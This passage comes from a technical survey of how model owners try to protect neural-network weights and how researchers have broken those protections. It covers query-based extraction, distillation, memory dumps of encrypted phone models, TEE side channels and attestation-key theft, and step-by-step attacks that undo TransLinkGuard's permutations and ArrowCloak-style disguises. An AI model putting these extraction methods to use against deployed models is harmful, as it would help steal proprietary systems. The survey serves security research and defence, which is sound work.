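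Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used this algebra against commercial services in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For under $20, they recovered the final layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to symmetries of this kind, and found that the models' hidden widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

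The ReLU attacks described above do not carry over to the layers beneath. They start at the input and depend on flat regions separated by bends. Attention layers don't have this structure because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and models such as Llama also use smooth activations. The attacks also require tiny changes to the input, but a language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. A customer with a local copy may avoid this last obstacle by feeding the model altered token vectors directly.

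### Copying behaviour without recovering weights

Distillation avoids these difficulties because it trains a surrogate on the model's answers instead of trying to find the original weights. The surrogate can have a different architecture, and the original's depth, activation and disguise don't matter. An adversary who distills the model doesn't win the weight-recovery game, but may still get everything they wanted.

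Biswas and colleagues combined the two approaches. They extracted some of a network's weight directions, fixed them in a copy, and trained the rest of the copy on the original's labels. For two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the copies agreed with the originals on 56.4% and 58.3% of inputs, but they beat ordinary distillation on three measures of behaviour. The extraction stage used the originals' gradients, hidden activations and true weights, so an adversary with only labels would probably do worse.

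The researchers' smaller experiments show why agreement is poor evidence of weight recovery. On two small artificial networks, agreement was between 98.9% and 99.9%. When the researchers stopped using the true weights in the search for signs, the signs became less accurate, yet the finished networks still agreed closely with the originals because training had adjusted other weights to compensate. To show that an attack recovered weights, researchers have to compare the weights themselves, after matching the neurons' order and scale.

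A release scheme can't rule out distillation, because the adversary queries the model just as a customer would. Hiding the weights still makes copying more expensive, because someone who distils the model has to pay for training and accept some errors, while someone who has the weights can copy it exactly for almost nothing. An owner who hides the weights to protect their investment is relying on this difference in cost, which shrinks as training gets cheaper.

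### Rounding, labels and query limits

An owner can make answers less informative by rounding them. If a service rounds the output of 3·ReLU(2x − 1) to four decimal places, the three-query measurement has an error of up to 0.0002/ε. With a step of ε = 0.1, the error is at most 0.002 on a slope change of 6, which barely matters. With a step of 0.0001, it can reach 2. Rounding therefore does little when bends are far enough apart to allow large steps, and more when they are close together, as they tend to be in large networks. Errors in one layer also carry over into the next.

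The attacks that use only labels show the limits of this defence, because a label is an extreme form of rounding. The adversary compensates for the coarse answers by making very small changes to the inputs. This works only if the model's internal arithmetic is precise enough to respond to those changes, which is why Ito and colleagues assume high-precision computation. Running the model with fewer bits may therefore hinder extraction more than rounding its final answer does. This idea is worth testing, but the reasoning behind it does not prove that such a model is secure.

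Returning only labels makes extraction much harder, as the label-only experiments on small networks show. It also prevents the simple form of the attack on a language model's final layer, since the adversary no longer sees the scores. But distillation can still work from labels alone, and many customers need the scores, for example to judge how confident a diagnosis is.

Query limits are more effective against extraction. At 100,000 queries a day, the 2020 attack on the MNIST network would take a month, and the 884 million queries needed for the deeper CIFAR-10 network would take 24 years. Splitting the queries among several accounts would shorten these times. The limit would also have to be low enough to interfere with distillation, whose queries may look like normal use.

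A service can also restrict the inputs it accepts. Liu and colleagues' 2025 attack searched inputs with values from -1,000 to 1,000, but image pixels usually lie between 0 and 1. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 levels per pixel, would block those queries. It would also stop an adversary from halving the distance between two values of a pixel more than about eight times.

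These restrictions work when the owner runs the model. On a customer's own computer, the software calculates raw scores before it rounds them or picks a label, and the customer can read those raw scores from memory. The customer can also remove a query counter or an input check from the program. To enforce these limits there, the owner would need to run at least the input check, the counter and the step that rounds the scores or picks a label in hardware that the customer can't read or alter.

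## Encrypted models in phone apps and protected hardware

Many phone apps run a neural network on the phone itself. A bank's app, for example, may use one to check that the camera is pointed at a live person and not a photograph. The developer packs the model file into the app or has the app download it later, so everyone who installs the app gets a copy. Developers who want to keep the weights secret often encrypt the file.

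### Why an encrypted file still leaks

Encryption at rest, which scrambles a file while it is in storage, hides the weights only until the app decrypts them to run the model. The app must contain the decryption key or fetch it from a server, and it leaves the decrypted weights in the phone's memory.

A phone's operating system stops apps from reading each other's memory, which protects the user from malicious apps. It doesn't protect the developer's model from the user, who can take full control of their own phone and read any app's memory. A stronger cipher wouldn't help, because the user can read the decrypted weights from memory without breaking it.

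Extra layers of encryption fail for the same reason. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a loan app that encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive, and encrypted the archive as well. The app had to remove both layers to use the models, and the researchers found decrypted models in its memory. The developer of a malware detector left the model unencrypted but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that it takes as input. A stolen copy would be useless without this list, but the researchers recovered the list too.

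### How many apps protected their models in 2020

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran a model on the phone. To tell which models were encrypted, they measured how random each file looked. On a scale from 0 to 8, encrypted files score almost exactly 8, while most ordinary model files score between 3.5 and 7.5.

By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) didn't encrypt their models at all, so anyone could copy the weights by unpacking the app. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores.

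The researchers then chose 82 apps that seemed to have encrypted models and ran them on their own phones, using a deliberately simple tool to look for decrypted models in memory. They got the model running in only 29, partly because many of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted models from 18 of those 29 apps, which is 62%, although the paper gives 66%. This rate isn't an estimate for all encrypted apps, because the researchers favoured popular models when choosing the Chinese apps. A more determined adversary would probably have succeeded more often. In 12 of the 15 cases the paper lists in detail, the tool found the decrypted model intact just before the app released the memory that held it.

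Those 18 successes affected 347 apps, because developers often buy the same model from a specialist supplier. One model for detecting live faces appeared in 81 apps. If a supplier sells a model to many developers, the least careful of them determines how well its weights are protected. A thief has a financial motive, since one supplier charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline.

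Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose models they had obtained, and five replied. One had not known its models could leak. Two said they had no practical way to prevent leaks, and one of those was waiting for hardware that could protect the models.

### Software protection in 2026

The 41% figure is about six years old and may not describe current apps. The July 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues describes how software defences have developed since then. Many use obfuscation, which rewrites a model to make it harder to read. The tool ModelObfuscator renames parts of the model, hides its parameters and adds layers, which increases running time by about 1% and memory use by about 20%. Its developers later found that an attacker could still recover information by watching the model run. Their next tool, DynaMO, reduced the share of weights that an attack extracted from 98.76% to 52.52%.

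Another tool from the same group replaces the model file with program code, which leaves no separate file to find. But other researchers have rebuilt working, retrainable models from similar compiled programs. A fourth tool, MMGuard, ties a model to one app, so a copy moved elsewhere gives poor answers. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added about 0.45 seconds to the model's start-up. However, MMGuard's checks run on the customer's phone, where the customer can study and change them.

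Huang and colleagues argue that obfuscation has a basic limit, because the disguised model must still compute the original function when an authorised user runs it. They also say that stealing models from phones is "far from trivial", since developers use their own encryption methods and file formats. Software protection can therefore make theft slower and more expensive.

The survey also describes THEMIS, a defensive watermarking tool that has to extract a model from a finished app and change some of its weights. It succeeded in 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81%). This is indirect evidence that models are still exposed, because an adversary who could do the same would have the weights.

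### Decrypting weights only inside a TEE

A more secure design decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, describe how the weights get there. If the whole model then stays inside the TEE, the process has five steps:

1. The TEE sends the owner's server a signed report on its hardware and the program it has loaded.
2. The server checks the signature and confirms that the owner has approved that program.
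3. The server and the TEE agree on a key that the rest of the device never sees.
4. The device downloads the encrypted weights, and the TEE decrypts them in its own memory.
5. The customer's input enters the TEE, which runs the model and returns only the answer.

The second step has to cover the program as well as the hardware, because a genuine TEE would offer no protection if the customer could load a program that decrypts the weights and prints them.

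In the fifth step, the TEE must also hide the numbers that pass between layers, because they could be enough to calculate the weights. It can also enforce limits on queries, inputs and outputs, which a customer could remove from an ordinary program.

At best, this design limits the customer to black-box access. Mao and colleagues say they don't try to prevent attacks that use only the model's answers.

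### Running a whole language model on a phone

Running everything inside a TEE can be very slow. Mao and colleagues found that their own system was 8 to 9 times faster than whole-model TEE inference, but still 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than an unprotected model. These figures imply that whole-model protection made inference roughly 20 to 40 times slower than an unprotected model. One reason is that an ordinary TEE can't use the graphics processor or other chips that speed up neural networks. More than half of the apps with models in the 2020 study used a graphics processor.

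Most phones with Arm processors have a TEE called TrustZone. It divides the phone into a normal world, which runs the usual operating system and apps, and a secure world with a small, separate operating system. The secure world was designed for small tasks, but language models need a lot of memory. Llama-3-8B takes up about 8 gigabytes even at 8 bits per weight, while phones have at most 24 gigabytes of memory. Setting aside 8 gigabytes permanently would leave too little for other apps, but loading the model each time is slow. In one test, preparing the memory, starting the software, and reading and decrypting the weights added 11.6 seconds. Processing a 512-token prompt without an accelerator then took 164 seconds.

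*TZ-LLM*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025, a different group from the designers of TaylorMLP), reduced both delays. The phone stores the model's key in encrypted form, and only the secure operating system can decrypt it. The secure operating system gives the key only to the program that runs the language model. Because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order, the program can load and decrypt later layers while it computes earlier ones.

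TZ-LLM also lets the secure world use the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for this kind of arithmetic. The two worlds take turns using it, and the hardware locks the normal world out during the secure world's turn. The NPU's full control software has about 60,000 lines, any of which could contain a flaw that exposes the weights. Wang, Shi and colleagues moved only about 1,000 lines into the secure world and left scheduling and power management outside.

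The tests used four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on a development board with 16 gigabytes of memory. The table compares TZ-LLM with three alternatives on realistic tasks.

| Compared with | Time to first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A simple TEE design without an NPU | 76–91% shorter | 1–23% faster |
| An unprotected model loaded from storage each time | 5–28% longer | 1–5% slower |
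| An unprotected model kept in memory | 8–21% longer for two tasks, and about 2.5 to 3.7 times as long for short conversations | 1–5% slower |

The second row is the fairest measure of protection's overhead, because an unprotected model also needs loading when it has to share a phone's memory with other apps. Most of the delay in the last row comes from loading, and keeping some weights in secure memory between uses reduces it. Other apps also run up to 6.7% slower while the model processes a prompt.

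TZ-LLM has a serious gap for a model owner who distrusts the customer. TrustZone stops other software from reading the secure world's memory but doesn't encrypt it, so the phone's memory chips hold the decrypted weights. Wang, Shi and colleagues exclude physical attacks on those chips and expect future Arm hardware to fix this with memory encryption. Until then, a customer with laboratory skills can attack the memory of their own phone. GuardiaNN, an earlier TrustZone system in Huang and colleagues' survey, keeps the model encrypted in main memory and decrypts it only for computation in the secure world.

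TZ-LLM also reveals the sizes of the blocks of weights and how long each NPU task takes. Its designers say this may expose the model's structure but not the values of its weights. They knew of no public report of a side-channel attack stealing a language model's weights from a phone.

Huang and colleagues found that phones still lack a widely adopted system for running models in a TEE without special work by the developer. Such a system would have to support many model formats, software libraries and chips.

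### Confidential computing on graphics processors

Servers can protect much larger models. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine (a complete operating system and its programs) from the people who run the server. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) have a confidential-computing mode that extends this protection to the GPU. A company could run another company's model on such a server in its own building, and its administrators would not be able to read the weights through the server's software.

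*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the parts work together. The GPU starts in a confidential state, and the hardware encrypts its connections to the main processor and to any other GPUs. The model's owner, or anyone else who needs to check the server, receives one report on the virtual machine and another on the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only after both pass attestation. The design protects the weights in the main processor, in the GPU's memory and on every connection between them.

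*PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about a model and its use, uses a similar arrangement with the Hopper H100 GPU. The virtual machine doesn't trust the GPU until it receives an attestation token showing that the GPU has the expected configuration.

The overhead depends partly on how much data crosses the encrypted connections. If the model fits in the GPU's memory, its weights cross once, when it loads, and the later traffic is mainly prompts and answers. The overhead should therefore be smaller for a server that runs one model for long sessions than for a server that keeps switching models.

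The GPU's protection depends on the main processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's design, points out that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before sending them to the GPU, and that it has full control over the GPU's configuration. An adversary who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore get the weights without attacking the GPU.

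### Whom the owner has to trust

With a TEE, the owner has to trust the chip maker instead of the customer. The chip's design must be sound, the manufacturer must keep its signing keys secret, and the secrets built into each chip must be impossible to extract. The owner also has to assume that the customer won't succeed in tampering with the hardware.

The chip's attestation key is especially important because the owner's server can check the device only through a report signed with that key. An adversary who gets a valid attestation key can sign a false report for an ordinary program running outside any TEE. The server then sends that program the model's decryption key, and the adversary can decrypt the exact weights without analysing the model.

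Wide distribution makes this worse. If every customer receives the same weights, one successful attack reveals them to everyone. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 0.1% chance of breaking their device's protection, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. An adversary can also choose which device to buy, so the weights are only as safe as the weakest hardware the owner accepts.

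### Side-channel attacks on protected models

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) demonstrated a side-channel attack on Intel's SGX, a TEE that isolates a single program. The attack recovered all the weights and biases in a network's first layer, with an average error of under 1%. The leak came from how the software accessed memory while computing activation functions. Programmers have long written encryption software to avoid such leaks, but they have paid less attention to them in machine-learning software.

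*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) exploits the deterministic memory encryption used in many TEEs, which always produces the same ciphertext when the same number is stored at the same address. If a memory location holds 5, then 7, then 5 again, an observer can tell that the first and third values are equal without learning what they are. The researchers recorded these repetitions while a network ran inside AMD's SEV, then used a second network, trained for the purpose, to turn the record into weights for a surrogate model.

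The attack needs no queries and no knowledge of the original model's architecture. A yes-or-no classifier needs only one run, while a classifier with more labels needs at least one run per label. Across more than 8,000 sets of generated weights, the surrogates scored between 77% and 97% on test data.

Yuan and colleagues call these weights "functionality-equivalent", meaning that the surrogate can do the same task, not that it gives the same output for every input. The attack therefore doesn't win the weight-recovery game. Some of the copies may also be poor. Guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no task with equally common answers, so 77% is well short of a faithful copy.

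Other attacks recover only the architecture. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used small timing differences to identify the architecture of networks inside Intel's SGX, with an accuracy between 93.6% and 97.3% depending on the software that ran the network. Knowing the architecture helps with attacks that recover weights, such as *HyperTheft*, which is more accurate when the adversary has this information.

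Park and colleagues also describe manufacturers' responses to earlier attacks. After one group recovered weights from SGX using the processor's own power readings, updates obscured those readings while SGX was on. An update can also block the method *HyperTheft* uses to observe encrypted memory on AMD processors. On Intel's SGX, even an administrator can't read the encrypted memory through software, so the same attack would need physical access to the hardware.

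### Attacks on memory and attestation keys

Two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat its memory protection. Both use a device placed between the server's memory modules and their slots. According to The Hacker News (2025), the TEE.fail equipment cost under $1,000. The attack extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including some attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

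The researchers also used stolen attestation keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, so that AI workloads could run without any TEE protection. They attacked keys rather than a particular model's weights, but an adversary with a stolen key could obtain a model's exact weights by signing a false report, as described above.

AMD's newer processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops software from reading encrypted memory. TEE.fail gets around this feature by reading the encrypted data as it travels to and from the memory modules. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), this makes attacks based on repeated ciphertexts possible again. In principle, a customer with physical access could therefore use *HyperTheft*'s approach even on a processor with ciphertext hiding, although neither TEE.fail nor *HyperTheft* demonstrated that combination.

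*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both 2025 attacks largely to deterministic encryption and concludes that a fix requires changes to the processor hardware. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encrypted output changed with every write, even when the same number was written again. Keeping track of those changes takes extra memory and time, which is one reason manufacturers chose deterministic encryption for TEEs with memories large enough to hold a whole language model.

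Some attacks on attestation don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so someone who has it can sign reports claiming that the chip runs newer, safer firmware than it does. An owner therefore can't solve the problem just by requiring the latest version. This attack also targeted keys, not model weights.

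AMD has introduced fixes for some attacks on its memory protection, but SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue any for TEE.fail. *PAL*M* likewise excludes attacks that use devices inserted between the processor and memory from its threat model.

These exclusions make more sense for a cloud provider than for a model owner. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist such attacks better because an attacker must install a device in the machine. When a customer runs the model on their own premises, the guards work for the customer, whom the owner is trying to keep out. The owner could release the key only to servers in a data centre run by someone the owner trusts, but the customer would then no longer be running the model on their own machine.

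## Permuted weights on an untrusted processor (TransLinkGuard)

Running a whole model inside a TEE is slow, so many designers use partitioned inference. The TEE keeps the secrets, does the light work, and passes the large matrix multiplications to a graphics processor or other fast chip in the same device. Xiong et al. (2025), in *LoRO*, report that their version slowed inference by a factor of 1.49, compared with 112 for a model run entirely inside a TEE. The weakness is that the device's owner can watch the fast chip and its traffic with the TEE.

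### Splitting the work

Memory is one reason to split the model. A phone typically reserves 16 to 64 megabytes for TrustZone, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026). In Llama-3-8B, the second matrix in each MLP alone takes up 112 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

In *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), the TEE computes only the activations and other nonlinear steps, about 1.5% of the work in one image classifier, and sends every matrix multiplication to a graphics processor. This was 4 to 11 times faster than running the whole network inside the TEE, even with the user's input hidden from the processor and its results checked. But Slalom leaves the weights on the processor in plain form.

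The simplest way to hide some weights is to keep a few layers in the TEE and leave the rest in plain form. An adversary can then copy the plain layers and retrain the missing ones. In *TransLinkGuard*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried this attack on a version of Llama-2-7B that answered 68% of a set of reading questions correctly. With less than 1% of the training data, the adversary's copy scored 45% when the TEE held the first block and 26% when it held the last. A model built by an adversary who knew only the architecture scored under 5%. A TEE has too little capacity to hold many more layers, so later designers looked for ways to disguise all the weights and leave them outside the TEE.

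### The dense-mask dilemma

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that many of these systems share. In this section, a layer computes XW, where X is the input, with one row per token, and W is the weight matrix.

1. The TEE releases a disguised matrix W̃ in place of W.
2. The processor computes XW̃ and returns it.
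3. The TEE uses its secret to turn XW̃ into XW.

One way to disguise W is to add a random matrix R of the same size. If the numbers in R are large and random enough, W + R reveals almost nothing about W. The processor returns XW + XR, and the TEE subtracts XR. But X changes with every input, so the TEE has to compute XR each time. This takes the same number of multiplications as computing XW, so the TEE saves no work by sending the layer to the processor.

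Practical schemes therefore use secrets structured so that undoing them takes little computation. The table applies the operation counts of Zhou and colleagues to one token and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

| Secret change to W | What the TEE does to undo it | Multiplications or divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Add a dense random matrix | Subtract XR | 16,777,216 |
| Change 1% of the entries | Subtract the effect of those entries | About 168,000 |
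| Add a matrix of rank 2 | Subtract its effect in two thin steps | 16,384 |
| Scale each column | Divide each output by its factor | 4,096 |
| Reorder the columns | Put the outputs back in order | 0 |

The cheaper secrets leave more of W in view. Reordering the columns, for example, doesn't change a single number inside them.

### Locking a layer by reordering it

TransLinkGuard relies on reordering with permutation matrices. One example is the matrix π with rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Multiplying a row of three numbers by π moves the first number to second place, the second to third, and the third to first, so (5, 1, 2) becomes (2, 5, 1). Multiplying the result by the transpose πᵀ restores the original order, because ππᵀ is the identity.

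Let W have rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0). For the input x = (5, 1, 2), the layer should compute xW = (9, 3, 11). The owner publishes πᵀW instead, which has the same rows in the order (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1). An adversary who feeds x straight into this locked matrix gets (11, 7, 4), which is wrong. If the TEE first reorders the input to (2, 5, 1), the processor gets the right answer, since

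(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW.

If the owner instead permutes the columns and publishes Wπ, an ordinary input gives the correct outputs in the secret order, here (11, 9, 3).

In each transformer block, TransLinkGuard permutes the rows of the matrices that receive the block's input and the columns of the matrix that produces the attention layer's output. Attention can then take an input whose values are in the block's secret order and produce an output in the same order, without using the TEE.

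An owner who merely shuffles neurons consistently gives away a working model, as explained earlier. TransLinkGuard avoids this by using a different order for each block, so that one block's output doesn't fit the next block's input. The second MLP matrix is locked too. The TEE has to make the pieces fit for every input, which the designers call authorisation:

1. The processor computes a, the activated numbers inside the MLP, and sends them to the TEE.
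2. The TEE adds a random mask m, reorders the sum with a secret permutation ρ, and returns (a + m)ρ.
3. The processor multiplies this by the locked matrix ρᵀW and gets aW + mW.
4. The TEE subtracts mW, adds the numbers that entered the MLP (a shortcut found in all transformers), and puts the result in the order the next block expects.

Without the mask, an adversary who sent (5, 1, 2) and got back (2, 5, 1) could read off the order. The TransLinkGuard paper describes m as a one-time pad, an encryption method that is perfectly secure if each pad is random and used only once.

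### What its designers tested

Li, Xie and colleagues tested five models, including Llama-2-7B. Protection changed accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. An adversary with less than 1% of the training data reached, on average, 1.01 times the accuracy of one who knew only the architecture. Copying an unprotected model gave 2.5 times that accuracy. However, the adversary in this comparison seems to have started without pretrained weights, even though anyone can download the models they tested.

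TransLinkGuard also argues that nobody can guess the permutation, because the chance is 1 in d! for a layer of width d. For d = 4,096, d! has about 13,000 digits. This rules out guessing the whole order at once, but an adversary who can find the numbers' positions one at a time needs only 4,096 successes.

TransLinkGuard reports that the TEE does less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic. This figure leaves out computing mW, which the paper says the owner or the TEE can do in advance. The paper counts operations and does not measure running time.

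Moving data in and out of the TEE also takes time. *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later design by an overlapping team, estimates that a scheme that visits the TEE for each of Llama-3-8B's 224 matrices would need 448 transfers per token. With 128 tokens of context, the transfers would total about 1.3 gigabytes and take about 1.3 seconds on a typical phone. CoreGuard authorises the input once and uses the same secret order in every later block. This saves time, but an adversary who learns that order can unlock all those blocks. CoreGuard also keeps the masking step, so it too needs a supply of mW values.

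### A shortcut for the noise

The mask brings back the dense-mask dilemma in another form, because computing mW takes as much work as computing aW, the product the TEE was meant to avoid computing. Saini and colleagues found that computing mW for Llama-3-8B on a server with Intel's SGX took over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token.

A much faster method is to prepare a small table when the model starts. The TEE picks K random vectors n₁ to n_K and computes the product of each with W. For each input it then draws K random coefficients α and uses

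m = Σ αᵢnᵢ and mW = Σ αᵢ(nᵢW).

With K = 10, the time per layer falls from 70 milliseconds to 0.23 milliseconds, and the memory falls from 224 megabytes (with the matrix stored as 32-bit integers) to 0.7 megabytes.

The TransLinkGuard paper doesn't describe such a table, and says only that mW can be prepared offline. Slalom, on which this step is based, uses each mask once. Saini and colleagues argue that a real system for large models would have to reuse its noise, and they attacked their own simulation of such a system. Their result therefore applies to versions of TransLinkGuard that reuse noise, not to the protocol with single-use masks. Some published systems do reuse secret values. Soter, for instance, combines ten secret vectors into hidden tests of whether the processor is computing correctly, and a related attack lets an adversary recognise those tests and falsify all other results.

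### Learning the noise and removing it

Each mask combines the same ten vectors with random coefficients. The masks in Llama-3-8B therefore all lie in a ten-dimensional space that an adversary can learn, even though each has 14,336 entries.

This example uses three entries, a single noise vector n = (1, 2, 2), and the permutation from the earlier example. If the adversary sends zeros, the TEE returns only permuted noise, such as (4, 2, 4), so all permuted noise must be a multiple of (2, 1, 2). The adversary then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (6, 4, 6). Subtracting 3 × (2, 1, 2) leaves (0, 1, 0), and no other multiple leaves a single 1 among zeros. This reveals that the permutation moved the first entry to second place, despite the mask.

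The full attack works the same way. The adversary can use about K responses to all-zero inputs to build a filter that turns any possible noise into zero. They then send one input for each position, with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere, and filter the response to find where the 1 went. This gives ρ, which lets them restore the second MLP matrix to its original order. The same procedure on the TEE's final step gives the order used by the next block, which lets them restore that block's attention matrices and first MLP matrices. The adversary repeats this block by block until they have all the weights in their original order.

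| Model | Inputs needed per layer | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| Llama-3-70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

These times are for K = 10 on a single processor thread. At this rate, the MLP permutations in all 32 blocks of Llama-3-8B would take about 3.3 hours, and those in the 126 blocks of the largest model would take about nine days. The attack failed when the adversary had fewer than K noise samples and succeeded every time once they had K. The adversary doesn't need to know K in advance, because the number of independent directions in the responses stops growing when it reaches K.

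This adversary wins the weight-recovery game. The rebuilt Llama-3-8B scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and ran at the model's full speed of 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 under protection.

### Larger tables and fresh noise

Increasing K only delays the attack, and the TEE's memory limits how large K can be. A TEE with 128 megabytes can hold tables of at most about 56 vectors per layer for Llama-3-8B. To fill the whole space, the owner would need 14,336 vectors per layer, and the table would be about 4.5 times as large as the matrix it was meant to replace. Saini and colleagues also tried choosing a random subset of the vectors for each mask. The adversary needed more samples but still succeeded every time.

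Fresh noise stops this attack but makes inference much slower. If the TEE computes mW for a new mask each time, the first token after a 128-token prompt takes 187 seconds instead of 3.61. With eight requests at once, output falls from 18.6 tokens per second to 0.5. A TEE on a modern server may have gigabytes of memory, but it still has to compute mW for each new mask.

The owner's server could compute single-use values of mW and send them to the device in batches. For Llama-3-8B, each token needs 4,096 numbers for each of 32 layers, or about half a megabyte at 32 bits per number. A 1,000-token conversation would use up half a gigabyte, and the server would do about a quarter of the model's multiplications in advance. The device would also stop working when it ran out of values, so an owner whose customers want to run the model offline would lose much of the benefit of releasing it.

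A TEE could also refuse suspicious inputs, such as long runs of zeros. Saini and colleagues expect this to make the attack harder but not to fix the flaw. For instance, the adversary could still send the same ordinary input twice and subtract the responses to get a sample of pure noise.

Single-use masks may not be enough on their own either. The adversary can read a before it enters the TEE and the restored result when it comes out. In models like Llama, where normalisation can wait until the next block, that result is a linear function of a and the numbers added to it. With enough varied inputs, the adversary should therefore be able to recover the hidden matrix by least squares, whatever mask the TEE used, much as in ThatE10's attack on TaylorMLP.

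Li, Xie and colleagues considered an adversary who imitates the whole step from a to the restored result. They argued that this adversary would have to learn roughly a third of the network's weights, and tested this by resetting and retraining those weights. The retrained Llama-2-7B scored 5.3% on school mathematics problems, compared with 42.7% for the original. But solving for one layer at a time from its own inputs and outputs is much easier than retraining all the layers together, and neither they nor Saini and colleagues report trying it.

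The mask also does not protect the published matrices. If the owner started from a public base model, an adversary can match the reordered rows to the base model's rows, as with shuffled neurons, without sending the TEE any inputs.

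## Masked weights and the public base model (ArrowCloak)

Many owners who use partitioned inference want to protect a model they fine-tuned from a public one. The adversary can download the same public model, so it knows roughly what the hidden weights are before examining the disguised ones. This knowledge undermines many other disguises besides TransLinkGuard's reordering. ArrowCloak, a 2025 scheme, tried to remove this advantage, but two groups of researchers broke it in 2026.

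### How close a fine-tuned model stays to its base

As in the previous section, a layer computes XW, where X is the input and W is the weight matrix. Each column of W holds the weights for one of the layer's outputs, and we can picture it as an arrow with a length and a direction.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind TaylorMLP, used cosine distance in *Game of Arrows* to measure how far fine-tuning turns these arrows. Cosine distance is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles. Across three models and four datasets, a fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 away from its original public column, an angle of about 2 degrees. The next closest public column was 0.80 away, or about 78 degrees, and a random one was almost at right angles.

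Fine-tuning changes the weights so little because the fine-tuned model still relies on most of what the base model learned. The success of LoRA also suggests this, since very low-rank updates are often enough to teach a model a new task.

The small difference between the private and public weights still has a large effect on accuracy. Zhou and colleagues took the public version of BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, and fine-tuned it on 1% of the data for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The resulting model got 46% of the answers right, compared with 85% for an unprotected copy of the private model. Because the public weights alone are a poor substitute, the adversary needs the disguised weights, which contain the owner's changes, and uses the public weights to undo the disguise.

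### Matching directions (ArrowMatch)

Suppose a public matrix has the columns (2, 1, 2), (1, 2, −2) and (2, −2, −1), which are at right angles to one another. Fine-tuning changes the first column to (2.1, 0.9, 2). The owner then halves this column and moves it to third place, so the adversary sees (1.05, 0.45, 1) there.

Halving multiplies all three entries by the same number, and reordering moves the column as a whole, so neither changes the column's direction. The disguised column is still within 3 degrees of the public column (2, 1, 2) and close to 90 degrees from the other two, so the adversary knows which public column it came from. If a scheme reorders rows instead, the adversary compares rows.

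Wang and colleagues call their attack ArrowMatch. It has two steps:

1. For each disguised column, find the public column with the closest direction, and put the disguised column back in that position.
2. Rescale each column to the length of its public partner, then train the whole model briefly on a small amount of task data to correct the lengths.

In the example, the public column has length 3 and the disguised one about 1.52. Multiplying the disguised column by 3/1.52 gives (2.07, 0.89, 1.98), which is about 1% shorter than the private column. The rebuilt column has the same direction as the private one, and most of the owner's changes are to the direction.

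Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on BERT-Base, two sizes of GPT-2 and the image classifier ViT, with seven datasets. They attacked five schemes, including TransLinkGuard, Soter and TSQP. Soter multiplies weights by a secret number that the TEE changes from time to time, and keeps a fifth of the weights inside the TEE. TSQP first trains the model so that its weights look less like the public ones, then hides the scaling factors that the quantized weights need.

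The attack put at least 99.98% of the columns back in the right place. The adversary had less than 1% of the training data, and the rebuilt models were on average 1.67 times as accurate as models fine-tuned from the public weights on the same data, compared with 1.70 times for copies of the unprotected model. On SST-2, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the model rebuilt from a TransLinkGuard-protected BERT-Base was 91.7% accurate, compared with 91.9% without protection and 55.3% from the public weights.

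TSQP did slightly better than the others, at 1.64 times. With TSQP, the model's owner can move the weights only a limited distance from the public ones before the model's accuracy suffers. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning made no real difference to any of the results.

Earlier designers had mostly tested their schemes by training a model from the disguised weights. Wang and colleagues repeated this test and got results close to guessing, worse than if the adversary had ignored the disguised weights. The test makes a scheme look safe because scrambled weights are a poor starting point for training, but it doesn't measure whether someone can unscramble them.

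### How ArrowCloak turns the arrows

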